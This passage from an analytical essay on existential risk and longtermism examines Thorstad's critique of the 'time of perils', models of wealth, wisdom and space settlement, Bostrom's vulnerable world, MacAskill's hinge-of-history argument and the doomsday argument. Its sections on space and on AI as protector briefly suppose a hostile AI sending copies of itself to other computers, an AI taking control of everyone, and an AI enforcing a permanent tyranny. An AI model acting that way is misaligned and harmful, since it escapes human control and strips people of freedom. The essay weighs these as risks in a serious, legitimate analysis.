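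Some people also reject fanaticism, the philosophers' term for letting tiny chances of vast gains decide what to do. The mathematician Émile Borel recommended ignoring probabilities of around one in a million, while the philosopher Bradley Monton puts the threshold at 5 in 10¹⁶. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill argue that the case for reducing existential risk does not require fanaticism. They suggest that $1 billion of well-aimed spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet. Thorstad replies that their figure leaves out the uncertainty about whether the danger will later fall. If the chance of that is 1%, the chance of both averting the catastrophe and securing a safe future is one in ten million, which is below Borel's threshold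 but far above Monton's.

The force of this depends on the numbers used. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whom Thorstad also quotes, relies on a 0.01% chance of Bostrom's 10⁵² lives, and you can reasonably refuse to let a number like that decide what to do. A 5% chance of a 160v gain is harder to dismiss, because people insure their houses against much less likely events and the calculation assumes ordinary-sized centuries with no software minds.

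### When you are unsure how high the risk is

A constant r is suspicious for another reason. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. This gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving a century, which sounds possible, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the yearly figure is at least ten times too high. At 0.01% a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the survival chances, which gives 18%. Averaging the rates before compounding gives only 0.4%.

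The longer humanity lasts, the more likely it is that the lower rate was right. Laplace's rule of succession illustrates this. If we count three safe centuries so far, the estimated risk in the next one is 1/5, or 20%. After another safe century the estimate falls to 1/6, then to 1/7, and so on. The chance of surviving n more centuries is therefore 4/(4 + n).

| Further centuries | Chance of surviving them all, fixed 20% risk | Chance using Laplace's rule | Estimated risk in the century after |
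|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 17% |
| 10 | 11% | 29% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion | 3.8% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Humanity can now expect to survive about 58 centuries over the next billion years, instead of four. The estimated risk falls even though nothing has made the world safer, because dangerous worlds rarely last. Anyone still around after a thousand centuries was probably in a fairly safe world from the beginning.

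In the simple model, a 10% cut in risk is worth 0.1v at every level of r, so it is also worth 0.1v on average, however unsure you are about r. Uncertainty about r adds expected centuries mostly through worlds where the risk was low all along, and those worlds have hardly any risk to cut. Combining the large reduction possible in a dangerous world with the long future of a safe one would be double counting.

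*Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that this century's danger may come from a single event, such as building superintelligent AI. The reply is stronger if so. If this century has a one-off 20% risk and Laplace's rule applies to everything afterwards, starting from 20%, the 10% cut is worth 0.02 × 59v, or about 1.2v. That is twelve times the value in the simple model, but still far below 160v.

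### Why a high risk might discourage prevention

Thorstad's models concern what reducing the risk is worth to an impartial observer. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask how the danger of extinction affects people deciding whether to spend now or invest for later. They conclude that the danger makes people less patient, and so less willing to pay to prevent extinction.

In the model, each person has some chance of dying each year, and humanity as a whole has a separate annual chance, M, of dying out. A completely selfish person doesn't care which happens, since either would stop them from enjoying what they had saved. But someone who values their descendants' lives as much as their own can partly make up for their own death by having children. If the population stays constant, individual deaths don't affect the calculation. Having children can't make up for extinction,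 so a benefit t years from now is still worth only (1 − M)ᵗ as much as one today.

If the risk is 20% per century, or 0.22% a year, a benefit fifty years away keeps 89% of its value. Growiec and Prettner fear a vicious circle in which people accept that the danger is high, focus more on the present and invest less in safety, which raises the danger further. They suggest this could help explain why governments spend so little on preventing pandemics or AI disasters.

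The effect exists in Growiec and Prettner's model, but it looks small at the risks in question. They note that economic models typically discount the future by about 5% a year before accounting for extinction. At that rate, a benefit fifty years away is worth 7.7% of its full value, and adding a 0.22% yearly risk of extinction lowers this only to 6.9%. The effect also can't explain much of the present neglect, because a danger makes people impatient only if they believe in it, and Growiec and Prettner themselves say that governments mostly behave as if the risk were zero.

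They allow one exception, which is that people may support a measure they believe will lower the risk of extinction. That exception covers most of the cases that matter, since nobody proposes a safety measure they expect to fail. The paradox therefore applies better to long-term investments in general, such as schools or railways that would be useless if everyone died, than to efforts to prevent extinction.

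## Judging whether the danger would later fall

On Thorstad's figures, reducing existential risk is enormously valuable only if the perilous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. In *High risk, low reward*, he points out an obvious reason to expect neither. People who think the present is dangerous mostly blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will keep rising. Anyone who expects it to fall has to explain why.

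### Shulman's list

In 2022 the researcher Carl Shulman wrote that existential risk would quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. EA Forum's *Time of perils* reproduces his seven reasons, which are roughly these:

1. Wealth and technology protect people from every kind of natural disaster.
2. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation stop dangerous germs from spreading.
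3. Better technology lets countries that stay out of a nuclear war survive the nuclear winter.
4. Goods become cheap to make locally, so a damaged economy can regrow from a small part.
5. Settlements in space survive disasters on Earth.
6. AI that shares human aims blocks AI that doesn't, along with many other threats.
7. Advanced technology makes very stable policies possible, and the world will probably keep changing until it reaches some stable state.

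Ord's estimates for all the dangers he lists combine to about 18% per century. If the first five reasons completely removed the danger from nature, nuclear war, environmental damage and engineered disease, his figures for AI, unforeseen dangers and other human-made dangers would still combine to about 15%. Nearly all of the fall therefore has to come from the last two reasons.

The seventh is a good reason to think the danger will end, but not that it will end well, because extinction is a stable state too. Suppose that each century carries a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe and a 10% chance of reaching lasting safety. One of the two will probably happen within a few centuries, but the chance that safety comes first is only one in three. For safety to have better than even odds of coming first, it has to be more likely than catastrophe in each century.

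### Wisdom

Sagan warned that if humanity kept gaining power without wisdom, "we will surely destroy ourselves". Ord agrees and compares humanity to a young person who may grow up by acquiring virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. These would be virtues of civilisation as a whole, so humanity could become more patient even if the average person did not.

Thorstad objects that neither of them explains why wisdom should grow quickly or how it would cut the risk by as much as the argument needs. A drop from 20% per century to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction. For comparison, the world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk less than sixfold, from about 70,000 warheads at their Cold War peak to about 12,000.

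He tests the idea by considering unity. A government that cares only about its own citizens ignores most of the benefit of preventing a global catastrophe. But if a country with 5% of the world's population acted for everyone, the number of people it cared about would grow only twentyfold. India and China each have more than 15%, so for them the number would grow less than sevenfold. He is similarly doubtful about patience, because voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

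The unity calculation leaves out the danger created by rivalry between countries, which build nuclear weapons against one another and race to develop AI first. A united world would have less reason to do either, and that could reduce the risk by more than a factor of twenty. This isn't enough to defend the argument from wisdom, though, because Thorstad could still ask why anyone should expect the world to unite.

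### The proposals to pace AI

Attempts to slow AI in 2026 test whether societies can limit a dangerous technology in time, as Sagan hoped. In the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research.

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed that the law require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

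OpenAI's leaders made a different proposal at the end of November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggest measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that this measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable.

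Opposition comes from several directions. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The Associated Press reported in September that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Other critics want much more than a slowdown. Claims Journal reported in November that nonprofits including Public Citizen had sued leading companies to stop them from developing more advanced models at all.

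The timing is better than in Sagan's examples, CFCs and nuclear winter, where the warning came about forty years after the invention. Some of the people building AI are asking for limits before the systems they fear exist. But these limits are still only proposals, and a 90-day wait is a small step towards restraint that would have to last for centuries. The proposals also depend on rivals cooperating, which is the part of wisdom that Thorstad found hardest to explain.

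### Wealth

As countries get richer, pollution often rises and then falls, a pattern economists call the environmental Kuznets curve. People who have plenty gain less from consuming more and have more to lose. In a 2020 paper, the economist Aschenbrenner applied the same idea to existential risk. In his model, consumption raises the risk and spending on safety lowers it. He argued that we may be in a time of perils because we are advanced enough to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to want to spend much on preventing it.

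Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model so that technology raises the risk directly. Let A be the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume. They actually consume a fraction x of it and give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous uses. The yearly risk is a constant multiplied by

A^α x^β,

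where α measures how quickly technology raises the risk and β how quickly sacrifice lowers it. In their illustration, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the risk doubles too. But if people keep their consumption at its old level and spend the whole gain on safety, x halves, and the risk changes by a factor of 2 × ¼, or ½. Each advance therefore makes it possible to be safer without becoming poorer. If β were no larger than α, this would be impossible, and only giving up consumption altogether could prevent an eventual catastrophe.

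At first, people in the model are poor enough that extra consumption matters a lot to them, so they sacrifice none of it. They adopt each new technology, and the risk rises. Later they have more to lose and need extra consumption less, so they give up a growing share of it and the risk falls. Whether it falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If wellbeing has an upper limit however rich people become, humanity has some chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever. Otherwise, people never give up enough, and a catastrophe is certain eventually.

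In the simulation, the risk is about 0.1% a year today, rises for about another 25 years, and then declines. Humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

However, the decline is slow. With these settings, the formula gives a long-run fall of only 0.4% a year, and two centuries from now the yearly risk would still be roughly three-quarters of today's. The risk would take about 700 years to fall below 1% per century and about 1,800 to fall below 0.01%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the settings to make the curve easy to see, so none of these dates is a forecast. Still, their example supports hope for a very long future much more than it supports the idea that the danger will be over in two centuries. The long-run rate of decline is proportional to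 growth, so if AI raised growth from 2% to 20% a year, the risk would eventually halve every 17 years instead of every 170.

That raises the question of whether faster growth is itself dangerous. Some risk comes from technologies that already exist, such as nuclear arsenals, and some from inventing new ones. Faster growth reduces the time people spend exposed to the first kind. In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". But they add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that if running twice as many risky experiments at the same time more than doubles the danger, faster growth increases the risk from invention. There is then a trade-off, and the safest growth rate may be moderate. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a forum post, similarly concludes that stopping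 and continuing both carry risks, which have to be compared in each case.

Thorstad considers the wealth argument one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has three objections. The first is that most of the danger comes from technology such as AI and engineered disease, rather than from consumption. That was a fair criticism of the 2020 model, but it doesn't apply to the later one.

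His second objection still applies. Spending more doesn't always make people safer, because protective technology can be dangerous too. Full protection from asteroids would require a way to deflect them, but the same technology could steer one towards the Earth, so Ord thinks researching it is a bad idea. In the model, people can always reduce the risk by giving up enough consumption, but nobody knows whether that is true of the risks from AI or engineered disease.

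The third objection is that societies won't spend what they should. The economist and minister Andrew Leigh gives several reasons in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). A country that pays for safety gets only part of the benefit, future people can't vote or pay, and companies profit more from powerful technology than from safeguards. Successful prevention is also invisible, so politicians get little credit for it.

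The gap between justified and actual spending is very large. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death should be worth $100,000 per person. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on existential risk in 2020, or roughly one cent per person. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly underestimates total effort because it leaves out regulation and spending meant mainly for other purposes, but those would have to be enormous to close the gap.

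Competition can make the danger worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build human-level AI. In the model, splitting the same resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. In a large enough market, companies race even though the expected value of winning is negative.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn their result. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while technology speeds up, and an avoidable catastrophe becomes certain. Unlike the argument from wisdom, the argument from wealth explains why people might eventually be willing to pay for safety, but they may still not pay in time.

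### Space

The astronomer Milan Ćirković agrees with Sagan that humanity has to settle space to survive in the long term. Suppose a disaster has a 20% chance of wiping out any given planet in a century. If the planets' fates are independent, the chance that three are all wiped out in the same century is 0.8%, and for five it is 0.03%. Survivors could also resettle the planets that were wiped out.

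Settling other planets would protect well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these are a small part of the total risk. If settlement completely removed the risk from nature, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, Ord's total would fall by only about 0.3 percentage points. For the larger dangers, the planets' fates may not be independent. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine that an AI system could take control of everyone on Earth and then fail against "a few stubborn Martian colonists", or that scientists who designed a germ to kill everyone could not get it to another planet.

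He may have judged disease too quickly. A journey to Mars takes months, and a colony that expected trouble could refuse ships from Earth, so an accidental pandemic might well never reach it. A deliberate attack would be harder to keep out. Either way, the colony would have to make its own food, medicine and spare parts indefinitely, or its people would die soon after those on Earth.

The distances between stars offer better protection. Ćirković points out that if nothing can travel faster than light, settlers many light years apart could have years to prepare for a catastrophe elsewhere. But the nearest star is over four light years away, and a ship at 1% of the speed of light would take more than 400 years to reach it. Thorstad expects a civilisation spread over many stars to be millennia away, which is too late to end a short perilous period.

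Thorstad cites Daniel Deudney and Phil Torres, who argue that space settlement could increase existential risk, for example by contributing to war. Colonies with different governments and values might become enemies, and the ability to move large objects through space would give them very destructive weapons.

Some dangers might spread between stars. Self-replicating machines could travel from system to system, and a hostile AI could send copies of itself by radio to any computer that would run them. Physicists have discussed vacuum decay, in which space would shift to a lower energy state and the change would spread at almost the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. No warning could arrive much before it. Nobody knows whether anyone could trigger vacuum decay, or whether self-replicating machines could overcome a prepared defence.

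If such dangers are possible, every new settlement is another place where one could start. Suppose each star system has a one-in-a-million chance per century of starting a catastrophe that spreads to all the others. With 1,000 systems, the total risk is 0.1% per century. With a million, it is 63%. MacAskill assumed 100 million stars in his estimate of a trillion trillion future people. With that many, each system's risk would have to be below one in a trillion per century to keep the total below 0.01%. The large population that makes survival so valuable could therefore make survival harder to sustain. The expansion of the universe will put distant galaxies out of one another's reach, but only after many billions of years.

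### AI as protector

Thorstad sets aside the argument that many pessimists rely on most, that AI itself will end the danger. An AI system much more capable than people might design defences against new germs within hours and detect hostile AI before it spread. It might also help enforce treaties. Countries often refuse inspections because inspectors could learn their secrets, but an AI inspector could in principle report only violations. Shulman imagines such systems enforcing a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

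In a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, David Bernard breaks this hope into parts. Five of them concern the fall in risk:

- The AI is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks.
- It prevents anyone from building dangerous AI later.
- It keeps its good aims indefinitely.
- Nobody with bad aims ever controls it.
- No unknown danger arrives that it can't handle.

Bernard finds reasons to doubt each one. An AI might not be able to prevent wars between great powers, and its arrival might speed up an arms race. The precautions that keep its aims safe might also make it less capable. Some defences may be technically possible but politically unacceptable if they require people to give up too much freedom.

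If each of the five has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 33%. Bernard notes that they probably aren't independent, because an AI able to handle every other risk could probably also stop hostile AI. That raises the chance. He still considers it reasonable to give a low probability to the full argument, which has 18 parts, including several about ethics and the value of the future. Shulman thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach a robustly safe state. Some of this difference comes from the extra parts, since you can believe that the danger will fall without believing that the future will be good.

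The most serious objection is that a system able to stop every dangerous act could also stop every act of resistance. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes what Ord calls a "world in chains", in which a global regime uses surveillance and indoctrination to rule forever. That would itself be an existential catastrophe. If AI has a 70% chance of bringing lasting safety and a 30% chance of bringing permanent tyranny, the danger ends quickly in both cases, but the 30% still counts as part of the risk during the perilous period.

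Hope for a permanent protector and fear of a permanent tyranny both depend on AI being able to keep a political arrangement in place for millions of years. No regime has ever lasted nearly that long, which is a reason to doubt both equally, and someone who still believes in the protector has to take the tyranny seriously. It might be possible to build a protector without creating a tyranny, for example by letting an AI system enforce a few weapons bans and nothing else, but people would have to agree on those limits before the system became too powerful to change.

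### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck, not careful policy.

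He illustrates this by imagining that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, nobody knew that a bomb would need material that is very hard to produce. If bombs had been easy to make, Szilard could have tried to keep his idea secret, but other physicists would soon have had it too. Governments could have banned glass or electricity, but enforcing the ban would have required constant surveillance and harsh punishments. Even then, many cities would probably have been destroyed.

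Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing terrible things, countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly. By "devastation" Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in the world's economic output that lasts over a decade, so the hypothesis doesn't imply extinction. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

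Suppose one major invention in 1,000 is a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The chance of finding none in the next 1,000 inventions is 37%, and in the next 5,000 it is 0.7%. Inventing more slowly would only spread the same risk over more time. The long-run risk changes only if people stop inventing, run out of things to invent, or find a way to survive a black ball.

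Each of the four hopes faces a problem in a vulnerable world. Greater average wisdom is not enough, because even if only one person in 100 million wanted to destroy civilisation, there would be 83 such people. Wealth pays for defences, but growth also brings new technologies sooner, and some of them may have no affordable defence. Settling other planets helps if the damage stays on one planet, but settlers would take the dangerous knowledge with them. Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world would need much stronger preventive policing and global governance. AI as a protector comes closest to providing these, but it also carries the greatest danger of tyranny.

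Milder measures could address particular dangers. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. This would protect against some engineered germs without putting everyone under surveillance, but it would not protect against other kinds of black ball.

A vulnerable world is also compatible with a time of perils, because a vulnerability can be removed. An affordable defence against a weapon, for example, would end the danger from that weapon. But another invention may create a new vulnerability, which gives some support to Thorstad's suspicion that the risk would return from time to time instead of staying low.

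The table compares the four mechanisms, starting from a risk of 20% per century. The wealth figures come from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, which starts from a lower risk, and the other entries are rough judgments.

| Mechanism | Length of the perilous period, N | Post-peril risk per century | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and agreed limits | Could be short, but nobody has given a good reason to expect it | About 1% if the risk falls twentyfold | Rivals refuse to cooperate, or a few people ignore the limits |
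| Wealth | About 7 centuries to get below 1%, or less with faster growth | Keeps falling, to 0.01% after about 18 centuries | People don't pay for safety, or money can't buy it |
| Settling the solar system | Probably at least a century | Still close to 20% if AI and engineered disease can follow the settlers | Planets' fates are linked |
| Settling other stars | Probably millennia | Very low for local disasters | War, or dangers that cross between stars |
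| AI as protector | Possibly less than one century | Perhaps 0.01% or lower | AI has the wrong aims, or enforces a permanent tyranny |

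## Testing the claim against the odds of living at a special time

People in many ages have thought their own time decisive, and almost all of them must have been wrong, because there can't be many decisive times. In the third century BC, Li Si, an adviser to the king of Qin, urged him to conquer the other Chinese states without delay because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages". The king succeeded, though his dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later. Li Si had a better case than most, since later dynasties kept much of what Qin built, but hardly anyone now thinks that campaign decided the course of all history.

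MacAskill uses Li Si's advice as a warning. His argument against the claim that we live at the hinge of history doesn't depend on estimates of the danger from AI or engineered disease, so it is a useful check on arguments that do.

### A very low starting probability

MacAskill wants to know whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or invest it for their successors. He therefore measures influence, which is the expected good from spending a unit of resources directly at a given time. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the world economy grows at 4% a year, the money's share of it also grows sevenfold. This makes investing attractive unless the present offers unusually good opportunities for spending.

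He tests the claim that we are among the million most influential people who will ever live, in a civilisation that goes on to settle the stars. He starts from the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of all observers in your group. For example, if you live in Scotland and know nothing about how funny you are, your chance of being one of the 100 funniest people there is 100 in 5.4 million. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of drawing three royal flushes in a row. If only 100 trillion are still to come, it is one in 100 million.

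Evidence can raise a low probability, and the Bayes factor measures how strong that evidence is. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. (A footnote in MacAskill's chapter instead gives the formula for the odds on the hypothesis after seeing the evidence.) Multiplying your starting odds by the Bayes factor gives your new odds. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a factor of about ten million. A medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives a factor of around 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology could be millions of times stronger than a good trial.

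A claim that starts with a very low probability can still be believable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about one in 10⁶⁸, yet you believe your eyes when you see it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, you suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill calls claims like the perfect order "fishy" because another explanation is much more likely. When someone concludes that they live at the hinge of history, the other explanation is that they reasoned badly.

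Suppose that everyone who is among the million most influential people realises it, and that one in 1,000 of everybody else wrongly believes the same of themselves. If the starting probability is one in 100 million, a person who holds this belief has about a one in 100,000 chance of being right. To raise this to one in ten, only one person in 11 million could make the mistake. MacAskill thinks it is much more common, because current events are more vivid than past or future ones, and because people like him, who want more work on preventing extinction, have a motive to overstate the case for it.

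### What is already unusual about the present

MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual in two ways that don't depend on anyone's judgment about AI.

One is that everybody lives on a single planet, which Parfit and Sagan saw as a danger. This also makes a given sum of money a much larger share of everything humanity owns than it would be in a civilisation spread across many stars. People can also talk to almost anyone else instantly, whereas a message across the galaxy would take 100,000 years.

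The other is the speed of economic and technological change, which MacAskill considers the strongest argument against his view. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year and, as Thorstad also argues, even 2% growth could not last another 10,000 years. Fast growth also means humanity develops new technologies sooner, including any that could decide its future. MacAskill writes that anyone who sees even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should see at least a 10% chance that it falls within these 10,000 years.

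Spreading that probability evenly over those hundred centuries gives this century a 0.1% chance. An even spread over the billion years for which the Earth may stay habitable would give it a chance of one in ten million. So a fact that nobody disputes has raised the probability 10,000-fold, far more than the "decisive" factor of 100. This weakens MacAskill's complaint that the evidence is informal, since a large part of it is beyond dispute.

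MacAskill replies that these facts favour the next few thousand years as a whole, and give little reason to pick this century over the next one. People may stay on Earth for tens of thousands of years, and even after they settle the solar system, a signal will take only about an hour to cross the diameter of the asteroid belt. Rapid change also makes long-term plans harder to carry out. This is a good reply for a philanthropist deciding whether to spend now or save. But Parfit wrote about the next few centuries, and MacAskill says he is testing a bolder claim than Parfit's. If the decisive moment came in 2180, for example, Parfit would be right, and the philanthropist should still have waited to spend.

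The even spread is also questionable. In comments on an early draft, Ord proposed a starting assumption that gives more weight to people who live early. MacAskill rejects it, partly because it treats "most influential" differently from "funniest". There is a good reason to do so, though, because extinction or value lock-in would leave later people with less to decide but would not affect how funny they were. MacAskill agrees that people who live early may well have more influence, and the estimate has to account for that somewhere, but he wants to count it as evidence rather than in the starting probability.

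### Mogensen's correction

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill addresses a different claim from Parfit's. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity survives and spreads through the galaxy, whereas Parfit thought humanity's survival depended on what happened in this period. If we knew MacAskill's version was true, we would have no urgent reason to prevent extinction this century.

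The obvious repair is to say that the expected number of future people is astronomical, while allowing that the actual number might be small. This greatly changes the starting probability. Suppose N now stands for the number of people alive today or still to come, in millions, rather than the number of dangerous centuries. If you knew N, your chance of being among the million most influential of them would be 1/N. Since you don't, your chance is the average of 1/N across the possible futures, not 1 divided by the average N.

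Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation, which he puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last. Suppose that a trillion trillion people follow if it is not.

- The average of N is about 9 × 10¹⁷, and 1 divided by that is about one in a million trillion, as MacAskill said.
- The average of 1/N is 0.1 × 1/7,700 plus a negligible amount from the large future, or about one in 77,000.

The correct figure is more than ten trillion times higher. It is still low, but a Bayes factor of about 8,600 would raise it to one in ten. The same reasoning is simpler for centuries. If there is a 1% chance that this century is humanity's last, there is at least a 1% chance that it is the most influential one left, because no others would follow.

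Nearly all of the one in 77,000 comes from the possibility that humanity is about to die out, and even the most influential person in a doomed generation may have little influence. If nothing could have saved that generation, this person's rank gives no one a reason to act. People in that generation would have had about as much influence as anyone could if extinction had been preventable, because a vast future would have depended on them. Mogensen's correction therefore helps the case for acting now only if people alive now can change the odds of extinction, which is a separate premise that needs evidence.

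### Whether influence keeps growing

MacAskill's second argument extrapolates from history. People's influence over the distant future has grown with their knowledge, so people in later centuries will probably have more of it than we do. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew out of straw, and probably thought slavery and torture were entirely acceptable. That person knew nothing of asteroid impacts and could have done nothing about them. If they had wanted to improve the distant future, they would have done better to leave their money to us. Even in 1970, scientists had not yet thought of nuclear winter, and population ethics hardly existed as a subject.

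Mogensen objects that MacAskill compares the past mainly with the present, and so shows that we are unusually influential by historical standards. By MacAskill's own reasoning about random people, that claim should start out very unlikely too. Mogensen also objects that MacAskill does not clearly distinguish spending from investing. MacAskill counts persuading more people to care about the future as investing, but he seems to treat changing a society's values as spending. If investing means doing anything for the sake of a distant benefit, everyone who works to prevent extinction is already investing.

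The most important objection for the choice between spending and saving is that MacAskill compares how much good money does at different times, not how much good the two options do at the same time. Suppose a unit of money did 1 unit of good in 1900 and 5 units in 2000, whether its owner spent it or invested it. Influence, as MacAskill defines it, would have grown fivefold, but nobody at either date would have had a reason to prefer investing. To justify saving, he would have to show that its value has risen relative to spending, and he doesn't try to.

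The trend toward greater wisdom also depends on later people existing and being free to act, so it will not reassure someone who expects extinction or lock-in within two centuries.

### What MacAskill has written since 2025

MacAskill has since moved a long way towards the view he criticised. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, already interpreted him as calling the next century or so the most important in history. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he had been comparing two ways of thinking. The first is to assume that broad trends will continue and that our time is nothing special, and the second is to try to understand the mechanisms in detail, even if they imply a dramatic change. He had found the second more accurate about the early spread of COVID-19, the arrival of vaccines, solar power and AI. He added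 that superforecasters do not share many of his current views.

This record is informal, as he admits, and consists of forecasts that came true or failed within a few years. It is good evidence that some people forecast technology well, but weaker evidence that they can recognise a decisive century, because nobody has ever been able to check such a judgment.

MacAskill's other reason is better. Companies are increasing their investment in AI so fast that it is going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He therefore expects faster progress in the next five to ten years than in any other decade. In 2022 he had objected that fast growth could not distinguish this century from later ones, but a rise that happens only once can.

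MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) conclude in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that AI research effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year once it matched human effort. Institutions would not speed up as much. If the events of the past century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

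In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than extinction or an AI takeover, such as institutions that AI enforces indefinitely, or the first division of resources in space. He argues that history's constant change so far doesn't rule out a lasting outcome, just as a roulette wheel spins unpredictably before the ball settles. Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill* lists related work from January 2026, including *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*.

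If the future's value were settled at an even pace over ten million centuries, each century would account for a ten-millionth of the total. MacAskill now gives this century about three million times that share. His 2022 argument is still a good reason to ask for strong evidence before believing that one century matters so much, but he evidently no longer thinks the evidence is too weak.

### The doomsday argument

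The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie used similar reasoning about random people to reach a grimmer conclusion. About 100 billion people have been born so far (the estimate in *Doomsday argument*, an Alignment Forum article, is 108 billion). Suppose humanity will die out after either 200 billion births or 200 trillion. If you are a random member of the human race, your chance of having any particular place among the first 200 billion births is 1,000 times higher if the total is the smaller one.

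Say you started with a 1% probability for the smaller total, based on what you know about wars, germs and AI. Your new probability is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001),

or about 91%. As Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, points out, you avoid this conclusion only if you started with a probability of around one in 1,000 or less. The exact number of births so far makes no difference, provided it is below 200 billion.

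The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached a related result using only a thing's age. If you observe something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95% chance that you are in the middle 95% of its lifespan, in which case its remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its age. For a species 200,000 years old, that means between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. When Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old, so the same reasoning gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2.7 and 24 more years. It fell twenty years later, and Scientific American counts this among the method's successful predictions.

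Gott's method is less useful for the next two centuries, because the answer depends on what you count and the argument itself gives no basis for choosing. The chance that something of age *a* ends within a further time *t* is *t*/(*a* + *t*). If you count years, and take humanity to be 200,000 years old, its chance of ending within 200 years is 200/200,200, or 0.1%. If you count births, with 100 billion so far and 132 million more each year, the chance is about 21%.

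It is also unclear who belongs in the group. Olum imagines that God tosses a coin and creates ten humans if it lands heads, or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. If you find that you are human, the reasoning behind the doomsday argument makes heads 99% likely if you could have been a chimpanzee, and 50% likely if you couldn't. Similarly, if our descendants gradually become a kind of being that doesn't belong in the group, the argument could be right about how few humans are still to be born even if no catastrophe kills anyone.

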